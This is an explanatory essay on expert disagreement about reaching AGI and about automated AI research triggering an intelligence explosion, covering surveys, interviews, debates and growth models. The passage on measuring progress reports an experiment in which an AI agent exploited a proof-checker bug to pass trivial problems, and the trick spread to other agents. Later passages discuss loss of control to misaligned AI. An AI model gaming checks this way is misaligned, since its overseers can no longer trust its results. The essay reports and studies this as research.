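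The answers to the reasoning questions suggest what respondents thought was missing. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, whereas a neural network learns patterns from examples. When asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 62% said at least half, and 25% said three quarters or more. Many respondents probably took "current approaches" to mean neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and wanted to combine these with older symbolic methods.

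AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't settle whether the respondents were right. The systems that produced them rely on neural networks, but also wrote many of their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step by logical rules. Respondents might disagree about whether this counts as combining neural networks with a symbolic technique or as a neural network using a tool.

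The methods have also changed since the survey. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from June that now includes results from the autumn, describes the change. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict text. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. This later training has begun to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. A respondent who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 could have been right about the methods of the time even if methods developed directly from them reach AGI.

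### Three positions behind one answer

People who doubt that scaling is enough can have quite different futures in mind.

| Position | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Nothing fundamental, only more computing power, more data and gradual refinement | Dario Amodei |
| Deep learning is enough but needs new ideas | New designs or training methods, still built from neural networks | Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun |
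| AI needs a different foundation | Something neural networks cannot supply alone, such as explicit symbolic reasoning | Gary Marcus |

The AAAI figure groups Sutskever's position with Marcus's. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research", because current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had estimated that AGI was a decade away but called the remaining problems tractable. Neither Sutskever nor Karpathy argued that the field must start again.

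Experts can agree that current methods are insufficient and still expect AGI soon. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's standard recipe cannot reach human-level AGI, even with additions to pretraining such as letting a model reason at length before it answers, look up documents and use software tools. They say it still lacks memory without a fixed limit, the ability to keep learning after release, and the ability to make sound decisions in changing environments. But they think AGI may be possible within a decade or less, and large research communities are already working on these gaps. They call such work an "evolution" of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new designs or training procedures. They think today's paradigm may evolve fairly smoothly to AGI and beyond as developers add components to it.

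The line between scaling and new ideas is also less sharp than it sounds. Forecasters often measure growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, mostly through many small improvements. People who believe in scaling are therefore already counting on a steady supply of new ideas. They disagree with Sutskever about whether the remaining ideas are as small as the earlier ones.

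### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun argues that to choose a good action, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to, which requires an internal model of how the world works. LLMs learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and LeCun thinks this does not give them an understanding of the world. If he is right, more text and larger networks will not provide it. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling it "complete BS" that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, he grants that today's models are useful but says "Absolutely no" to the idea that they lead to human-level intelligence.

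Most researchers would agree that planning needs some model of the world, but they disagree about whether a network can acquire one from text. Genewein and colleagues think current systems already build implicit predictive models by recombining human concepts. They think more robust models might either emerge with further training or need deliberate design.

The mathematical results count against the broadest version of LeCun's claim, because a system can hardly solve a famous open problem without some way of working towards a distant goal. His physical examples are harder to answer. He told MIT Technology Review that nobody has a household robot as agile as a cat because current systems cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Such a robot would have to handle situations that, unlike mathematical problems, don't follow stated rules. But many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive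 work, so a system could meet them without controlling a body. Part of LeCun's disagreement with the AI companies is therefore about what they are trying to build.

LeCun expects human-level AI, but he told MIT Technology Review that it would not arrive within two years and that huge conceptual advances were still missing. He proposes a neural network that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, instead of predicting every detail. He left Meta to build it at his own company, AMI Labs, and was still arguing for this approach in Paris in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. AMI Labs has raised about $1 billion, so LeCun has a commercial interest in this debate, as Amodei does. Gamble's interview appeared in the newsletter of one of the company's investors.

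### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, holds that intelligence comes from repeatedly acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. LLMs learn largely from text that people wrote. Developers normally freeze the network's parameters before release, so the network itself doesn't learn from mistakes it makes in use.

Genewein and colleagues agree that watching other people is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. A hospital record might show that a doctor gave a drug but omit the symptom that prompted it. A system that copies the doctor's choices from the record could then prescribe the drug to the wrong patients. Trying actions and seeing the results would expose the error.

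The growth of reinforcement learning partly answers this criticism, since current models get a lot of practice on tasks with consequences. Models can also keep notes, look up earlier work and read long histories, which partly makes up for their frozen parameters. But they mostly practise on tasks that developers choose before release. Genewein and colleagues still consider learning beyond a single context (the material a model can take in at once) a large open problem.

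Other sceptics cannot easily rely on Sutton for support, because his 2019 essay on AI's "bitter lesson" is also a standard argument for scaling. If intelligence rests on search, more computing power allows more search and therefore more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues reply that adding power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, which again takes new ideas.

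### Marcus on unreliable generalisation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning alone can produce general intelligence. He thinks neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He argues that more data lets them handle more cases but doesn't fix this weakness, so AI needs another component that can apply rules reliably. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence of failures on unfamiliar tasks and inconsistent reasoning over many steps, though researchers dispute whether these show a fundamental limit.

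AI's solutions to open problems are weak evidence that it is reliable, because mathematicians and proof checkers can discard its wrong answers. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. If a checker rejects every wrong proof, 500 independent attempts give the system a 99% chance of success. Without a checker, someone who relies on a single attempt has a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer. A system could therefore make great discoveries in mathematics and still be too unreliable to manage a company's accounts unsupervised.

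Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind list inventing facts and handling uncertainty poorly among the problems that might force developers to make major changes. Newer models have improved somewhat on all of these problems, but the team does not know whether this will continue. Marcus can be right only if the improvement stops well short of human reliability, and believers in scaling can be right only if it continues.

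### Amodei and the case for scaling

Believers in scaling rely on a regularity that has held over several orders of magnitude. As developers use more computing power, a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law:

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ

Here L is the error, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the remaining error by about 11%. Progress is slow but dependable, and believers see no principled reason for it to stop at any particular scale. They also point out that better prediction has brought abilities in coding, medicine and many other fields.

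However, the law describes only prediction error, so LeCun can accept it and still deny that low error amounts to understanding. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so the evidence that would favour Amodei is success on genuinely new tasks that require causal reasoning and many steps. Persistent failure on those tasks would favour the sceptics.

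Data could run out first. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text, but repeatedly training them on this text without improving it can make them worse. A better method resembles the one behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The model uses extra computation to improve on its first answers, learns from the improved ones, and repeats the process. This works best when there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

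In addition to larger training runs, Amodei expects progress to come from AI systems that are good enough at coding and research to help produce the next generation, which then does the same. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In the essay *Automating AI Research* (2026), his colleague Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. On this view, scaling only has to produce an AI system good enough at research to help develop AGI, rather than AGI itself.

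### DeepMind's routes to superintelligence

The DeepMind paper is mostly about what follows AGI, which it defines as a system roughly as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. By its standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

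| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, data and copies, and larger models | How much ability each increase adds |
| New paradigms | New designs or training procedures | Breakthroughs are very hard to predict |
| Groups of agents | Many AGI systems divide up work, as firms and markets do | How the abilities of a group emerge |
| Recursive improvement | AI helps to develop better AI | Whether the gains explode, fade or do something in between |

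Progress on one route can help the others, and all four may happen at once. In recursive improvement, an AI might write better code for its successor, produce better data to train it on, or belong to a group that becomes more efficient as its members specialise.

Because there are several routes, a limit on one would not necessarily stop progress. One possible limit is what the DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, calls the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The authors imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would develop general relativity. They suspect that today's rapid progress on tests reflects mastery of questions that people can already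 pose and check.

If the barrier is real, each system might stay near human level, but millions of them, each working much faster than a person, could together outperform any human organisation. Someone who thinks individual models will stay near human level can therefore agree with Amodei that superintelligence is coming. But if overcoming the barrier takes new concepts tested against the physical world, progress would have to wait for experiments that more computing power cannot speed up, such as those limited by the rate of a chemical reaction.

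The paper, written by specialists at a leading AI company, doesn't give odds for the four routes or claim to know which one AI will take. It presents obstacles such as the abstraction barrier as open research questions that might halt progress for years or only slow it down.

### Could narrow systems find the missing methods?

Dwarkesh Patel sided with the sceptics in June 2025, when he wrote that AGI was not around the corner because models could not keep learning on the job. He still thinks this limits them, but in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he abandons his earlier estimate that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

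1. AI does best on well-defined problems where it can check its answers, as mathematics shows.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, because researchers can try a change and measure whether the model improves.
3. Systems that are narrow but very good at AI research can therefore find the methods that today's models lack.
4. Better learning methods tend to work in many fields, so the systems that use them will be generally capable.

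Patel's main evidence for the first step is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He adds that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a proof partly for the ideas it brings, whereas AI companies mainly want a model that works better, even if no one can explain why.

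There is already some evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. But finding the methods that sceptics say are missing is not obviously a well-scoped task. A team trying to make a model train 5% faster knows what result it needs, while a team looking for a replacement for LLMs may get worse results for years before its approach overtakes them.

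Patel answers that breakthroughs often turn out to be combinations of existing ideas. He recounts the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2015, two years before they did. Many researchers already knew of its central idea, attention, which lets a network pass information across long sequences. A tireless system that had read everything might have put the pieces together. This is plausible, but easier to say in hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other ideas they could have combined and nobody could tell which combination would matter.

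Sarma and colleagues describe a form of scepticism that rejects the third step. On this view, current systems lack both what general intelligence requires and the creativity to invent it, so people will have to make the breakthrough. The abstraction barrier would be one reason to hold this view. Patel's examples cannot refute it, because they show AI recombining known ideas, which these sceptics already think it can do.

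### Measuring progress without gaming the measure

Patel's argument relies on researchers being able to measure progress. Cindy Wu objects that if a measure is even slightly wrong, the AI will exploit the error, and people will have to make costly repairs later. Somebody also has to supply data and training tasks that reflect the measure, and Wu thinks Patel skips this work by assuming AI will automate the data.

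Patel proposes several measures besides a model's error on unseen text, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never played or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also suggests training a model only on text from before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. Genewein and colleagues use almost the same thought experiment to illustrate the abstraction barrier. They expect the model to fail, while Patel wants to use the test to guide research. If every model scores zero, though, the test won't help researchers decide which change to try next.

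He also argues that real advances improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models also proved useful elsewhere. Gaming one measure should not improve results on all the others, so using a wide range of tests gives some protection against mistaking gaming for progress.

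Patel reports a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the data gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in medicine or law, and Patel infers that an AI good only at machine learning could do it too. This is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it is less informative about jobs such as video editing, where someone has to judge the quality of the result.

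Genewein and colleagues agree with Wu about how hard the problem is. They call evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, since nobody knows how to build a finite test of general intelligence beyond the human level. They describe an experiment in which checking failed even in mathematics, where it is supposed to be easiest. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference, and one agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

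Researchers could use goals that are harder to fake, such as making real scientific discoveries. But discoveries are rare, so the AI would get little feedback and improve slowly. Wu's objection becomes one about speed if reliable measures exist but are slow, and remains one about the path if no practical measure can distinguish general intelligence from skill at passing tests.

Patel's argument means we should ask sceptics not only whether fifty more years of current methods would produce AGI directly, but also whether systems built with those methods could, as researchers, discover what is missing. Someone in Sutskever's position could easily say yes, and would then disagree with Amodei mostly about speed. LeCun could also say yes, and he might then be right about LLMs but still be surprised by how soon something replaces them. A sceptic who says no disagrees about the path, and we can't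 describe that disagreement as a difference in expected dates.

Even if current methods can reach general intelligence, it remains unclear how much the resulting systems would discover. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement may take off, but holds that nobody knows how far it would go, let alone how fast. AI researchers could find a way for models to keep learning on the job, which would resolve Patel's old complaint, and then make little further progress.

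## What 25 researchers expect when AI does AI research

Whether AI can find the methods it still lacks depends on how much research it can do by itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what they expect as AI takes over more of AI research and development (R&D). Most described the same early steps but disagreed about what would follow.

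### How the interviews worked

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations from participants and through professional contacts, including some from a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

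Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four used to work at such companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

This recruitment method favours people who already take the subject seriously. The team tried to offset this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but researchers who find the idea silly had little reason to accept an invitation. The counts from these 25 people are therefore a poor guide to the whole field.

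Field alone read the transcripts and grouped recurring ideas into themes, so we don't know whether a second reader would have grouped them the same way. For questions with a few possible answers, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one anonymised transcript at a time and had it choose a category or mark the answer as unclear. The conversations also varied, so a low count for a concern may only mean that few people raised it.

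### The three stages most participants expected

Seventeen participants described a progression like this:

1. AI speeds up research, mainly by helping with code, but people still have to supervise it closely.
2. AI handles parts of a research project on its own, while people decide the overall direction.
3. AI runs complete research cycles, from the idea through the experiment to the next idea.

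One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at machine learning research. A professor expected people to become the bottleneck at the third stage and expected companies to remove them "by all means".

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) had already reported the first part of this account, finding that researchers expected coding to be automated first and thought generating ideas would be harder. That part has held up well. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. That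 puts Anthropic well into the second stage. The first stage was easy to predict, though, because many researchers were already using coding assistants when they were interviewed.

Participants agreed less about how AI would reach the third stage. Of the 21 people who clearly addressed this question, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field's (2026) essay on the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. The sceptics thought AI would first need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

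Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones. One PhD student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience have trouble picking out the valuable ones. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, which doesn't help them find exceptions.

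Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. This is some evidence against the student's view, but recognising a rare idea that changes the field may require a different ability from choosing well among ordinary ones. People can therefore agree on the order of the three stages but disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach the last.

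### Where the predictions diverge

Field and colleagues write that "predictions diverge" about what happens after AI systems become autonomous developers. The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion included the condition that the process eventually no longer needs people. Nearly all the participants were willing to discuss such an explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but only some expected it.

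Two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. The claim in the paper's abstract that researchers agreed recursive improvement was possible is therefore slightly overstated. Even those who did agree could have thought it very unlikely.

According to Field's essay, participants accepted that AI can improve AI development but argued about the word "recursive". If an AI system finds a way to train its successor for 10% less money, AI has already improved AI development. An explosion also requires the successor to find further improvements fast enough that progress keeps accelerating.

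Field writes that the most common reason for doubting this would happen soon was the belief that AI may first need a breakthrough. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews. Some participants regarded it as an engineering problem that the industry would solve by building more, so their doubt was about speed. Others questioned the path itself, because they thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth altogether.

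Five participants mentioned a shortage of data. One company researcher thought self-improvement would take off only after models could reliably judge and rank their own answers, because people would then no longer slow progress down. Another expected self-improvement to be a gradual change that everyone could observe, and rejected the "all or nothing view" of it.

According to Field, participants also split over whether the outcome would be good, and this split was independent of the first. Optimists thought people could still set the goals and benefit from faster science. Pessimists argued that once research goes better without human oversight, companies will have a reason to remove it.

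Participants also disagreed about timing. The popular claim that experts disagree only on speed fits the interviews up to the point where AI can do research on its own. After that, the sceptics and the believers expect different courses of events.

### Company researchers and academics

Researchers' views of the path to automated research often depended on where they worked. Most at the leading companies thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. Former company researchers had mixed views. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The group included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, so recruiting a few different people could have changed the pattern.

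The groups also differed in how much they talked about the subject. All the company researchers reported regular discussions at work, which their leaders encouraged. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about it. Another said that academics who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Participants offered several explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they watch their own systems overcome one objection after another, often months before outsiders see the results. The companies also depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what they can do, whereas academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI.

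If company researchers are more confident because they have seen more, academics should move towards their view as the results become public. If the cause is mostly self-selection or money, the split could last for years. The four former employees have seen the inside of a company but no longer work for it, and their views are mixed. This suggests that inside experience is not enough to convince everyone, but the group is very small, and some may have left because they were already sceptical.

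Company researchers have since become more outspoken. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing it. Employees who only wanted to advertise their products would be unlikely to ask for ways to slow their development. But we can't infer from the number of signatures how many of their colleagues disagree.

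### Agreement about risk, secrecy and rules

Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Seventeen participants worried that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. Six warned that whoever automated research first would gain a lead nobody could close.

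Participants who agreed about the risk did not necessarily expect the same future. Of the 25, 20 ranked the risk so highly and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Someone who gives explosive growth a 10% chance can consider it as urgent as someone who gives it 90%, if the consequences are bad enough.

The abstract also says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, only ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal. Four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that companies would sell weaker versions. Field and colleagues do not explain how these figures fit with the 17.

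Those who expected secrecy pointed out that releasing a system would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access would be a waste. A startup founder made the opposing point that companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need revenue to show investors. This dispute is about what companies will want, and what they choose would affect how much warning everyone else gets.

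Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is hard to apply when AI already helps with most code. One company researcher opposed fixed limits partly because automated research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Objections like this depend on what a person expects to happen once AI research is automated.

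Transparency was more popular than fixed limits. The abstract reports that almost all participants favoured measures to increase it, but only five clearly said they preferred such measures to fixed limits. The others may have wanted both.

### What rivals could sign together

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues shows how much people from different institutions can agree on in writing. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and everyone wrote in a personal capacity. The authors chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and several had already argued for taking an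 intelligence explosion seriously.

They state that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also say preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an explosion driven by better software alone, which would compress years of progress into months or less. One reason is the number of automated researchers a company could run. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work, which works out to 20 million researchers. They say this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

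Whether this workforce would set off an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better software makes the automated workforce larger or more capable, but further improvements also become harder to find. Let λ measure how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the authors' model of fully automated research, each doubling of software quality takes

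2^(β − λ)

times as long as the doubling before it. The ratio r = λ/β therefore decides what happens. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, they get longer and progress fades.

The table's first column of numbers uses the authors' averages for λ and β and their assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second swaps λ and β to show what happens when r is below 1.

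| | Authors' averages | Values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.01 and 1.40 |
| r | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 131% |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 12.5 years |
| Pace of progress afterwards | 11 times faster | 11 times slower |

Both columns start with fully automated research and the same rate of progress, and the evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues take their averages from estimates for three subfields of AI, whose central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of the three 90% ranges is entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high.

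The model also leaves out other obstacles. If the computing power needed for experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. The authors call the evidence on this mixed. They say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as three-month training runs, would hold progress back, and no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

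Some of the authors go further individually. According to Lermen (2026), Pachocki predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. The joint paper says only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", and gives no probability or date for an explosion. People who disagree about whether r is above 1 can sign that text if they agree that the possibility deserves attention.

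The authors also agree that AI could advance faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that whoever leads could escape the checks that normally limit power. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways of slowing or constraining an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. They present most of the specific measures as things governments "should consider". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research organisation where Chan works, is blunter and lists "a speed limit on capabilities growth" as one option. The paper doesn't specify what the limit should be or when a government should stop a company's research.

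As in the interviews, agreement is strongest on transparency. The authors want companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, because these figures would allow better estimates of r. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau as automation increases. It is less hopeful that new data will resolve the dispute, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works may interpret the same figures differently.

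## Kokotajlo and Erdil on whether automated AI research speeds itself up

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil first debated the future of AI in November 2023 and met again in November 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo is an author at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil forecast AI progress at the research organisation Epoch AI, then co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. He now does research at Google DeepMind. They disagree most about what happens once AI can do AI research on its own, a question on which the interviewed researchers also disagreed.

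### A question about dates, an answer about causes

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, opened by suggesting that a big crux between his guests was "just timelines", and asked how soon they expected extreme superintelligence. Erdil answered with a mechanism. He said the main difference was how much each of them believes in a software-only singularity, which he described roughly as follows:

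1. An AI company has a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data.
2. Better AI systems use that pool much more efficiently to make progress on AI research.
3. The progress yields still better systems, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out.
4. The company might get ten years of progress in six months.

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give a high probability to automated AI research speeding itself up. He put the probability at 10–20% over the next three years, and said that Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

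Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the same loop. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and today's limitations, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to "melt away relatively quickly". He thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He said this to correct Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years.

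| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a software-only singularity within three years | Over 50% | 10–20% |
| Main date | Full automation of AI research, slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Full automation, median 2040 |
| Expected in 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

The dates in the second row are for different milestones, so the 13-year gap between them is not a direct measure of disagreement. AI could automate its own research long before it automates everything else.

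The probabilities in the first row also mix speed with path. A singularity within three years requires companies to automate AI research in that time, and the automated research must then keep speeding itself up. Three invented forecasters show how the two requirements combine.

| | Believer | Doubts the dates | Doubts the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of automating AI research within three years | 80% | 20% | 80% |
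| Chance that the loop then takes off in time | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of both | 56% | 14% | 16% |

Both doubters' forecasts fall within Erdil's range. The one who doubts the dates expects the same explosion later, and so disagrees with the believer only about speed. The other doubts the loop, and expects AI to take over the research on schedule without an explosion. Erdil's emphasis on the loop suggests that he is closer to the second doubter, although his median of 2040 for full automation makes it likely that he also has some doubt about the dates.

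### How one number decides the outcome

A simple model shows why people who accept every step up to automation can still expect very different futures. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Let R be all the research effort so far. Software improves with effort according to

S = R^r

and AI supplies new effort in proportion to S. The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. This is a special case of the model in September's joint paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, in which twice as many researchers get exactly twice as much done.

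Each time S doubles, the automated workforce doubles too. But the next doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 11% less time. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much effort, so it takes 19% longer even with the doubled workforce.

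| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 119% | 100% | 89% |
| Time for ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | 12 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.4 years | 6 months | 2 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The gap keeps widening after that. Twenty doublings take about 8 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.2, and 164 times as long if r is 0.8.

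When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about nine times the length of the first doubling, if r is 1.2). No real process could do this, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a given chip. A value above 1 means only that progress accelerates until it approaches that limit or until r falls. Erdil's description therefore includes the loop eventually fizzling out, and it matters how many orders of magnitude of progress come before that.

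This disagreement is about the path as well as the speed, even though the software reaches its tenth doubling in every column. When r is 0.8, software improves more and more slowly on a fixed stock of chips, and sustained progress comes to depend on building more hardware. That takes factories, power plants and money from the rest of the economy, so many more people are involved and can see it happening. When r is 1.2, most of the change can happen inside one company's data centres.

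We cannot tell from the published estimates which column is right, because the joint paper's widest range for r includes every value in the table.

### Experiments need hardware

The model assumes that doubling AI labour doubles the amount of research. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and the experiments use the same scarce chips. If a company adds automated researchers but no hardware, each one gets a smaller share of the chips.

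Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple assumption, that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

effort = √(labour × computing power)

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR and took part in the 2023 debate with Kokotajlo and Erdil, assumes that a company with fixed hardware needs four times the labour to double its research effort. In the model, each doubling of software now raises research effort by only 41%. Even if r is 1.2, the next doubling then takes 26% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 35 times as long as the first. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

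How much of this correction the published estimates of r need is unclear, because hardware grew quickly in the years they cover.

Believers can reasonably reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments on its existing chips. Labour and usable computing power then grow together, and the threshold for r goes back to 1.

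Whether the saving helps depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses methods that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might test such a method, see no benefit and discard it. If they have to test at the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, cheaper computation does not let them run many more useful experiments.

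### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Cotra's square-root formula has an elasticity of 1, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. With an elasticity below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. The table below keeps hardware fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and uses the standard constant-elasticity formula.

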